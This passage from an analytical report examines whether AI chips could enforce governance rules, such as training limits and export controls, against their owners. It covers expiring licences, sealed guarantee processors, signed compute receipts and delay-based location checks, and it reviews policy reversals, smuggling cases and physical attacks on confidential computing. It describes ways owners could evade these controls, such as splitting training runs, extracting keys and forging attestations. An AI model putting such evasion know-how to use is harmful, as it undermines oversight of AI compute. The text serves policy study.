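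Asking for different terms and changing suppliers were ordinary policy decisions for an elected government. The blacklisting went further by threatening Anthropic's business with third parties, and the courts disagree about whether it was lawful. The pressure did not make Anthropic drop either limit, but the limits stopped mattering to the Pentagon once it could buy from companies that did not insist on them. Other suppliers may also have learned to avoid such a dispute. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

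A hardware lock would probably not have changed much. Suppose Claude had run only on chips that enforced Anthropic's two limits, though it is doubtful that a chip could recognise surveillance or autonomous warfare. By Schelling's reasoning, threatening Anthropic would have been pointless if the company could not remove the lock. But the Pentagon could still have gone to OpenAI, and could have punished Anthropic for building the lock.

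The lock might also have hurt Anthropic in court. Lin relied partly on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. A chip that refused certain work would have come much closer to the sudden shutdown that worried the appeals court. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June then barred suppliers from disabling or degrading models that the military depends on unless the government approves. The lock would have bound the Pentagon only if it were in every supplier's chips. In practice that would take an act of Congress, and Congress could prohibit the two uses directly.

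### Policies that Washington reversed

Executive Order 14110, which introduced the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so it was about as legitimate as a policy change can be. Chips that automatically reported large training runs could have kept sending reports, but no official would have been required to read them. A fixed limit built into the chips would have survived the election, and people who had voted for the repeal could reasonably have objected to that.

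The AI Diffusion rule lasted an even shorter time. The Commerce Department issued it a week before Biden left office. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

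Nvidia had campaigned openly against the rule, so the change easily meets the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that requires the industry to have wanted it and worked for it. It is much less clear whether the change went against the public interest. The European Commission had also complained, because the rule capped sales to some EU members, and American officials argued that it would damage relations with dozens of countries. Location checks or licences in the chips could have made the caps easier to enforce. But if the Commerce Department had controlled the licences, it could have dropped the caps just as quickly.

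US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred exports of the most powerful chips. Nvidia designed slower ones for the Chinese market, and designed another, the H20, when the department tightened the limits a year later. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025. In July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would allow them again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share. A regulation in January 2026 replaced the presumption that officials would refuse such sales with case-by-case review.

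This reversal had arguments in its favour beyond Nvidia's profits. Officials said that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and revenue from China helps to pay for Nvidia's research. Critics replied that the government was selling exceptions to a security rule, and the export-control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The administration was entitled to choose the policy, but its method was harder to defend. Huang's access to the president also makes capture a more plausible explanation here than in the other two reversals, although a favourable decision after a meeting does not prove that the meeting caused it.

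Nvidia built the H20 with much less computing power than the H100, a physical limit that no signed update could remove. That limit held, but it made no difference in December 2025 because the government allowed the sale of another chip.

Expiring licences would have made the decision to sell easier to reverse, because a later administration could refuse to renew a licence but cannot recall ordinary chips once they are in China. They would also have left Chinese buyers dependent on each new administration, giving them a strong reason to buy something else.

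### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is a problem of weak enforcement. It would count as capture only if someone in the government wanted the rule broken or tolerated it. The main difficulty with export controls has been that a small agency has to track compact, valuable goods through chains of resellers in many countries.

Nobody knows exactly how many restricted chips reach China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the US government halted H20 sales. The figures are hard to combine because one counts chips over a year and the other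 gives a dollar value over three months, but both are too large to be explained by a few people carrying chips in their luggage.

Criminal cases give firmer evidence about particular schemes. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of a scheme to divert them to China, and that the conspirators had set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The indictment contains only allegations, and some of the servers may not have reached China.

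Few resources went to enforcement. According to Grunewald and Fist, the Commerce Department had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. With so few people checking, even a large penalty might not outweigh the profit.

Hardware would probably have made more difference here than in any of the other cases. Dummy servers can satisfy an inspector who counts boxes, but they cannot produce a reply that requires a particular chip's secret key. With a location check, officials would have known which chips had gone missing, and an expiring licence might have stopped those chips from working. The Chip Security Act is meant to address this problem. The institution wanted to keep its rule and the hardware would have helped enforce it, so nobody would have had to decide whether chips should override the institution. However, a location check does not cover chips that left the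 factory without it, and an official still has to act when a chip fails to reply.

### Orders that courts and legislators stopped

Institutions also held several times. Lin's March 2026 injunction stopped measures that the president had personally ordered in the name of national security. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and in August the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had complied for more than five months. But Anthropic had already spent 27 days under the ban and begun to lose customers, and the designation under the second statute remained in force.

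The Supreme Court stopped a much larger policy on 20 February 2026, when it ruled by six votes to three that an emergency-powers law did not authorise Trump's sweeping tariffs. Two of the six justices were Trump appointees. Trump announced new tariffs under a different statute the same day. In both disputes the executive had more than one law to rely on, so it could continue after losing under one. A chip that enforces a fixed limit would do so whichever law the government relied on, which is an advantage over a court order. But it would also enforce the limit when the government had a good reason to lift it.

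Legislators have resisted pressure too. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that was meant to keep states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Several large technology companies had supported the idea. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws.

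The rules that were reversed most easily were those a president or a single department could withdraw alone. Congress had not voted on Executive Order 14110, the Diffusion rule or the terms for selling the H200. A statute would have been harder to reverse, and it would not have required new chips.

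## How a chip could enforce a rule

The second premise of the argument for hardware is that a chip can apply a rule against its owner's will. Researchers have designed several mechanisms for this. An operating licence limits how long a chip can run, and a guarantee processor can limit what it runs. Signed receipts could make it possible to add up the work of thousands of chips, and signal delays can show roughly where a chip is. Chip makers already sell many of the necessary parts, but mostly to prove things about a chip rather than to stop it.

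### Licences that run out

An owner cannot keep a chip running by blocking messages to it, because the chip stops when its operating licence expires. If smugglers hid chips in a warehouse, unplugged the network and shielded the room against radio, the chips would still stop once their licences ran out. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding down.

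*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes the exchange in detail:

1. The chip generates a long random number, called a nonce, and the owner's computers pass it to the licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce alone.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key etched into its circuits, and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
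4. If both are correct, the chip adds a set amount to its stored allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the chip stops.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so restarting a chip doesn't give its owner any unlicensed use. The nonce prevents the owner from saving one valid licence and feeding it to the chip again every week.

Petrie's design repeats this mechanism in thousands of small "security blocks", so that an attacker can't defeat it by disabling one place on the chip. Each block makes its own nonces, keeps its own allowance and does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, its share of the work stops and the chip's results become useless.

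The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 would barely be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks, but blocks three times as large would still use 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

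The nonces would not run out either. If a million such chips renewed every block's licence twice a day for five years, the authority would sign about 36 trillion licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any of the earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁵.

A cruder version could run on existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier proposal by Petrie, puts the licence check into firmware. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it checks its memory for an unused licence. The owner can store several in advance, so work doesn't have to stop each time one expires. The firmware measures use in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. At 1.5 billion ticks a second, a week's allowance would be about 9 × 10¹⁴ ticks. Every AI chip can already count its ticks, and comparing several clocks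 on the same chip might expose tampering. However, ticks pass at the same rate whether the chip is training a model or waiting for data, so this licence limits how long the chip runs rather than how much computing it does.

A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. In the RAND researchers' version, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a licence runs at 1% of its normal speed. A training run that should take 29 days would then take almost eight years, but the owner could still test the machine and request a new licence.

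The authority must also choose how long a licence lasts. If 20,000 H100s each have a week's allowance left when the authority decides to stop them, they can still perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a quarter of a run at the 10²⁶ threshold. Shorter licences reduce this amount but make honest users more vulnerable to a network failure. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage drives as a backup. Losing every copy of the signing key would be worse than a network failure, because all the chips would stop for good. The design carries this risk because a chip cannot distinguish an authority that has disappeared from one whose messages the owner is blocking.

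### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A licence controls the quantity of computing. It cannot allow a hospital's image analysis while blocking a large training run on the same machine, because the meter counts both in the same way. The flexHEG proposal addresses this with a guarantee processor, which can examine the work itself.

Petrie and colleagues would seal the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor into one enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves passes through the guarantee processor, which can also read some of the AI chip's internal state. Suppose the ruleset allows a powerful model to move only to approved machines. When the AI chip sends the model, the guarantee processor checks the destination, encrypts the data so that only the approved machine's guarantee processor can read it, and adds a signature. With this rule, a developer could run its model in a foreign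 data centre without letting the data centre's owner copy the model or remove its safeguards.

How much people have to trust the AI chip depends on where the second processor sits. If the second processor relies on the AI chip's own reports, a flaw in the chip could make those reports false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore favours an "interlock", in which the second processor sits on the path that data takes in and out of the AI chip. The network interface controller, which connects the AI chip to other machines, is already on that path. Another company might be able to build a replacement for it with less help from the chip's designer than changing the chip itself would require.

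The interlock could slow the machine down. Chips in a large cluster exchange enormous amounts of data, and Ansari found no published estimate of the cost of passing all of it through a second processor. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a 1–2% increase in total cost, perhaps 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% only with strong support from leadership. Without a measurement from a working device, nobody knows which of these limits the design would meet.

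When sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to open it, a circuit erases the device's secret keys, including the key that signs its attestations. The chip may still work, but its owner can no longer prove anything about it. For stricter rules, the same circuit could blow microscopic fuses and destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If the device only has to prove how its owner used it, an enclosure that reveals tampering may be enough. If it has to block forbidden work, it must disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rule. How well any enclosure could do this against a skilled attacker is a separate problem.

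Owners cannot avoid a new rule just by skipping an update, because the chip stops if a compulsory update, due perhaps every three months, is missing. They also cannot go back to an older rule, because each update has a version number and the chip rejects any number lower than the one in its secure memory. Some devices already have this protection. An update can change the time between updates, so whoever signs them could shorten it in a crisis.

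A sealed enclosure is easier to protect than scattered security blocks because engineers can concentrate their defences on one boundary. Ansari points out that this also creates a single point of failure. An attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats every rule on that device, whereas one facing Petrie's blocks would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. However, the blocks can only meter and stop the chip's work. They cannot check what kind of work it is or where a model is being sent.

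### Adding up one training run

A limit on training computation applies to a model, but each chip does only a small part of the work. If 20,000 chips shared a run of 10²⁶ operations equally, each would do 5 × 10²¹. Measuring each chip's share is fairly easy, but combining the measurements is harder. H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, network traffic and power draw, although Nvidia built them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

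In one approach, each guarantee processor signs a receipt for its chip's work and attaches it to the results it passes on. How the next device adds up the receipts matters. Suppose, for example, that the limit is 100 units of computation. Chip A does 40 units and sends its partly trained model to chips B and C. B adds 20 units and C adds 30. Chip D then combines their two versions, using 5 more. The true total is 40 + 20 + 30 + 5 = 95, so the run is within the limit.

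But suppose each receipt gives only a running total. B reports 60 and C reports 70, because both include A's 40. D adds 60 + 70 + 5, gets 135, and stops a run that has broken no rule.

In real training, chips exchange results constantly, so this error would grow very quickly. Suppose that in each round, two chips each do one unit of work, then exchange their running totals and add them together. After one round each shows 2, which is correct. After two rounds each shows 6 instead of 4, and after ten rounds 2,046 instead of 20.

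Listing each piece of work separately prevents double counting. Receipt 1 covers A's 40 units, receipt 2 covers B's 20 and receipt 3 covers C's 30. D receives one list with receipts 1 and 2 and another with receipts 1 and 3. It counts receipt 1 once, adds its own 5 units and gets 95. In a run on thousands of chips, the lists would soon become too long to be practical, so a real system would have to merge old receipts into summaries while keeping track of which work each summary covers.

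Developers who want to exceed the limit would try to hide work from the count. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, an open language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Receipts would link those jobs if each started from the previous job's output and all ran on equipped chips. If the developer ran the first 57 on older chips, the partly trained model would arrive without receipts and look like any other large file. The guarantee processor could reject models that lack receipts, but it would then also block honest users who had downloaded an openly published model. If it accepted models without receipts, the count would start from zero.

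Receipts also cover only the work the chips did for one model. A thousand H100s running at full speed for 30 days could perform about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If their owner shows receipts for 2 × 10²⁴, the chips may have spent the rest of the time waiting for data or training something else. To rule out a hidden run, the guarantee processors would also have to sign records of idle time, so that the records covered the whole month.

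Researchers have also proposed checking training runs afterwards. During training, the chips would regularly save copies of the unfinished model and record a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors would later choose a few stretches of the run, repeat them and see whether the results matched. This would require less new hardware, but the developer and the inspectors would need a computing cluster that both trusted, and the check could expose a breach only after it had happened. Ansari classes this method with on-chip counting as plausible but without a working prototype.

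### Location from signal delay

Export controls depend on where chips are, and satellite navigation is a poor way to locate them. Its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The main alternative is to time the chip's replies to a trusted computer, called a landmark server. The server sends an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns.

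Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message left, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cautious regulator might set the maximum distance at 1,500 km, since radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond.

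A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so cheating on the timing can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, because a congested network could also cause the delay.

This works better far from a border than near one. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,000 km from mainland China, so a chip that answers a server there within 10 milliseconds is not on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that time. Adding servers in other places narrows the area, but CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the check can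 place a chip in a region but not reliably in a particular building.

The location check also cannot show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia over the internet, the result would be the same. The reply also locates the secret key rather than the chip, so someone who extracted the key could use it to reply from an approved building while the chip ran elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead. They correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

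The most thorough assessment of ways to locate chips is CSET's September 2026 report. Its three researchers compared five methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and remote methods such as signal timing. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained in an interview that only visits and signal timing met all four standards (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as visits in every scenario.

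That result is about relative value and doesn't mean the system would catch most smugglers. CSET expects it to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the system's weaknesses have received too little attention. CSET is also more guarded about cost than earlier work. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the US think tank IAPS, called a version that needed only new software "relatively cheap". According to Ansari, it estimated that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends that officials let companies try different methods before making any compulsory, and that a certified third party run the servers so that no company has to report on its own customers.

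A location check does not by itself prevent a chip from being used. It would enforce a rule if the chip shut down after failing to show that it was near a trusted server, or if the licensing authority then withheld the chip's next licence. The Chip Security Act would not require either measure. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, claims that the bill prohibits kill switches and geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area), but the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring them.

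### What chip makers already sell

Some of the basic parts needed to enforce a rule have been in AI chips for years. Nvidia permanently stores a secret key in each H100 when it makes the chip. The chip checks that firmware carries a valid signature before running it, and it can produce attestations about its own configuration. It can also hide a customer's data from the company that owns the machine, a feature called confidential computing. Nvidia designed these protections mainly so that customers could safely share a cloud provider's computers. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips, as large training runs are, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

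Location checks have gone furthest commercially. In 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, runs a small program on customers' machines that sends operating data to Nvidia's cloud service, and Nvidia confirms the chips' integrity through attestation. The product also uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It also said that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the service. The records will be available for Commerce Department audits.

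Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the announcement was a change of direction for Nvidia, which had opposed tighter controls. Voltgrid News found no start date and no explanation of what would happen to a company that declined. It also reports that the attestation works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would exclude the H100. The chips supply the evidence, but the requirement to provide it belongs to the administrative layer described earlier, because it is Nvidia's own policy and Nvidia's managers could withdraw it.

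Others have apparently used similar methods for longer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, citing Reuters, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and is not a neutral witness. Nvidia's product is better evidence that location checks are feasible, at least with the owner's cooperation.

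### How long the rest would take

Ansari's taxonomy gives the broadest view of how ready these mechanisms are. Ansari reviewed research from 2022 to 2026 on regulating computing power, along with work on hardware security, and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari gave each mechanism one of four ratings, adapted from the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as a product or a functional prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas without a clear way to build them. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

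Signal timing in software was rated near-term in April 2026, and Nvidia's announcement has since moved it closer to routine use. On-chip counting, hardware off-switches and the flexHEG guarantee processor all need R&D. Another scheme would require several governments to sign before a large training run could start, and Ansari rated it speculative. The mechanisms ready now are mostly administrative, such as billing records, inspections, export controls and cloud providers' power to suspend an account.

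One researcher based these ratings on published papers, without testing the mechanisms, so the ratings would miss a chip company's unannounced prototype. They are also weak evidence of how well a mechanism would resist attack, because a product can be on sale and still be easy to defeat. But the general pattern is convincing, because the proposals' supporters describe the same gaps. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, yet expect early devices to compromise on security and the complexity of their rules.

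Even a finished design would take years to matter, because manufacturers would have to add it to their chips and developers would go on using the chips they already had. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding a guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. It estimates that the new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, based on data from the research group Epoch AI on Nvidia's sales. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work in earnest. If they started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones at the frontier between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The estimate for displacing old chips assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, old chips would stay useful for longer and replacing them would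 take more time.

The same document set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, because it expected companies to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and keep using them afterwards. It estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors could not be ready by then, so it also considered quicker alternatives. Engineers could add a guarantee processor to finished machines, for example by replacing the network controller or using a spare expansion slot, but an owner might find an added part easier to disconnect. New firmware would be faster still and would reach chips already in use, but it would depend on the protection those chips already had. It would also need the manufacturers' cooperation, because the chips run only firmware that their manufacturers have signed.

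## Can the rule hold against the chip's owner?

Most computer security relies on the machine's owner to help protect it. A bank, for example, locks its server room, watches for intruders and fixes the weaknesses it finds. A hardware-enforced rule has to hold even when the owner is the one trying to break it. Owners of AI chips can keep them for years, practise on spares and take a machine apart without anyone outside knowing. A state may also have laboratories that specialise in dissecting chips, and some influence over the companies that make them.

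An owner can assign more people to breaking the rule if the attempt doesn't have to stay secret. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the flexHEG reports, distinguish covert attackers, who want to seem compliant, from overt ones, who break the rule openly. A company evading a domestic regulation would have to be covert and could trust only a few employees, since any of them might report it. Even so, dozens of people at Volkswagen took part in the changes that let its cars cheat in emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly abandoned the treaty might assign thousands. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes a secret private project with $1 billion to spend as its main opponent, and treats a state that openly attacks the chips it holds as a harder test.

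### One chip or every chip

Some rules can still hold after an owner defeats the controls on a few chips. To run 20,000 smuggled chips without licences, an owner would have to defeat the licence check on every one. But a rule that a model must stay on approved machines may fail if the owner alters a single chip, because once the model is readable, the owner can copy it anywhere.

A limit on training is harder to classify. One altered chip adds almost no computing power, since a single H100 would need about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But the limit depends on chips adding up each other's signed receipts, and an owner who had extracted one chip's key could sign false ones. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a similar weakness in their scheme for encrypting traffic between machines, where one compromised device could read or fake messages from the machines that send it data. They suggest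 extra signatures to reduce the risk of faking. A system that counts operations would likewise need devices to check one another.

The most damaging attacks require no work on individual chips. Someone who finds a flaw in the firmware can write a program that exploits it on every chip of that type, and someone who steals the signing key can license as many chips as they like. For states, Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture the more serious threat, as it would be in every chip from that production run. States bound by a treaty might even help design the device. In *Part III* of the same series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. They think this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

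Petrie tries to force attackers to work on one chip at a time by using thousands of security blocks. The main type of block contains only a public key, so it holds no secret worth stealing. But identical blocks would share any design flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several types on each chip.

One type uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the licensing authority a copy. To renew a licence, the authority must supply 50 bits that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits, half the total, and would typically have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That leaves 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations. If the block accepted one attempt a second, trying them all would take about a year.

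Ansari thinks that altering thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state. Petrie and Aarne are less sure. They believe that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and find the cost per device hard to estimate. Petrie's $1 billion project could spend $100,000 on unlocking each of 10,000 chips, which is more than an H100 costs. Ansari may be right, but nobody has published the cost per device needed to settle the question.

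### Attacks on products already on sale

Most of the public evidence concerns confidential computing, which is meant to hide customers' data from a machine's owner. Virtually every cloud service relies on it, as do finance companies and defence contractors, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat it cheaply. Two attacks that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, compromised Intel and AMD's server protections using equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). KU Leuven, which led the work on Battering RAM, put the cost of its device at under €50. In 2024, some of the same researchers had broken AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, SecurityWeek reported.

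Those two attacks worked only on systems with an older type of memory. In October 2025 the WireTap researchers published TEE.fail, which extended their work to the newest protections from Intel and AMD. They recovered private signing keys from a protected machine. SecurityWeek reported that they also defeated attestation on Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia's system relied on the Intel or AMD processor in the same server. This result matters most for AI governance because, if an owner can forge attestations, a regulator can no longer tell whether a validly signed statement is true.

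Intel and AMD responded to all three results in much the same way, saying their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. AMD said it had no plans to address TEE.fail, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside research, according to The Hacker News (2025). This is a reasonable answer for the companies' usual customers. A hospital that rents a server mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators working remotely, and it can choose a provider that guards its buildings. Intel also points out that attestation can identify which owner controls a machine and is therefore responsible for protecting it, which helps the hospital but not a regulator who suspects the owner.

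Nvidia has since extended the feature on its Blackwell chips to cover several AI chips working together and encrypt the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This addresses one gap that Petrie and colleagues noted in 2025, but the system still relies partly on an attestation from the server's main processor. Newer verification research has not closed the other gap either. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove facts about large AI models, assumes that the attacker controls the host machine but excludes physical attacks on the hardware, including swapping one AI chip for another.

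None of these products had the kind of sealed enclosure that the flexHEG proposal calls for, so the attacks do not show that such an enclosure would fail. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did break an older IBM device. Whether the four would withstand an attack by a state is unknown. They are small security modules, whereas an enclosure for an AI chip would have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

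### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

A case from 2021 is closer to a hardware-enforced rule, because the manufacturer was trying to restrict what owners did with their own chips. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, so Nvidia made its new RTX 3060 mine Ethereum at half speed, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia said the limit relied on a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to control the card).

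Nvidia itself caused the limit to fail within weeks. In March it released a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code, and the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* (PC Gamer) reports that Nvidia said this was a mistake and withdrew the driver. But people had already downloaded it, and it had no expiry date, so they could keep using and sharing it indefinitely. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) points out that some of the other checks still worked, and that the driver ran on Windows, whereas large mining companies preferred Linux. Still, an unrestricted card could earn its owner about $5 a day.

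Nobody had to break the signature check, because it correctly accepted the faulty driver as genuine Nvidia software. Compulsory updates would have limited the damage. If cards had stopped working without a new driver every three months, the faulty one would have been useless by the summer. A limit built into the circuits, which no driver could lift, would have prevented the mistake altogether, but Nvidia could not then have corrected any error in the limit itself.

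### Flaws that nobody can patch

When engineers find a flaw in firmware, the manufacturer can sign a corrected version, and chips with compulsory updates must install it or stop working. AMD dealt with the $10 attack this way. Owners can still exploit the flaw until the update takes effect.

A flaw in fixed logic lasts as long as the chip. On Intel's processors, for example, no update to the low-level instructions can fix the weakness behind TEE.fail, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum. Ansari describes the same problem with cryptographic algorithms built into circuits. If somebody breaks the algorithm, only new hardware will help.

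Petrie's design has this weakness too. Etching the public key into the silicon prevents anyone from replacing it, but if the matching private key leaked, the chip would accept a thief's licences for the rest of its working life. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches. If a million chips were divided into 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them, which is still as many as the design is supposed to protect. Splitting each key among several holders would make theft harder, but it could not undo a theft.

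An unpatchable flaw can also hurt owners who obey the rule. If a faulty security block rejected valid licences, the authority could not repair it remotely, and the owner might lose an expensive machine. Designers must choose between a fixed rule, whose flaws are permanent, and a changeable one, which is only as safe as its signing key. Keeping the fixed part very small reduces the problem, because engineers can test it thoroughly, but does not remove it.

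### Chips outside the system

An owner can avoid the rule without breaking a protected chip by using an unprotected one instead. The estimate that new chips will take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace old ones concerns frontier development, and the old chips would still work after that. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this is tolerable. The Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-damaging gases over several years, and governments did the same with leaded petrol. By the same reasoning, a rule that covers all new AI chips will gradually cover most of the world's computing power.

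The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would provide 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three, even if none of them wore out.

But the comparison with ozone is weak in one respect. Each tonne of gas kept out of the atmosphere helps a little, whereas a single owner with enough old chips can break a limit on training. If the old stock were equal to a million H100s, 2% of it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Old chips would be a smaller problem for a rule that applied only to the largest runs of the day, because those runs would outgrow what the chips could do. For a fixed limit, they would be a growing problem for as long as they worked, because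 better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware.

Aarne and Petrie would use manufacturers' records to take a census of existing chips, then recall some to add the mechanism. They expect the census to miss little because a few large companies own most of these chips, but they concede that it could not rule out secret government data centres. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. The best are not dramatically less powerful than data-centre chips, but anyone who bought enough to train a leading model would attract attention. They also think home computers linked over the internet are an unlikely alternative. Ansari is more concerned, noting that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on machines spread across continents. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones.

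Chips made elsewhere may be a more lasting gap. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari cites conflicting assessments of how far behind it is, from several generations to near parity for some designs. Aarne and Petrie accept that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own advanced factories from leaving out the guarantee processor. Other countries would have to persuade it to include one. Requiring the mechanism on exported chips might even make the problem worse. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own development, and foreign buyers could react to locked chips in the same way.

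### Seals, samples and inspectors

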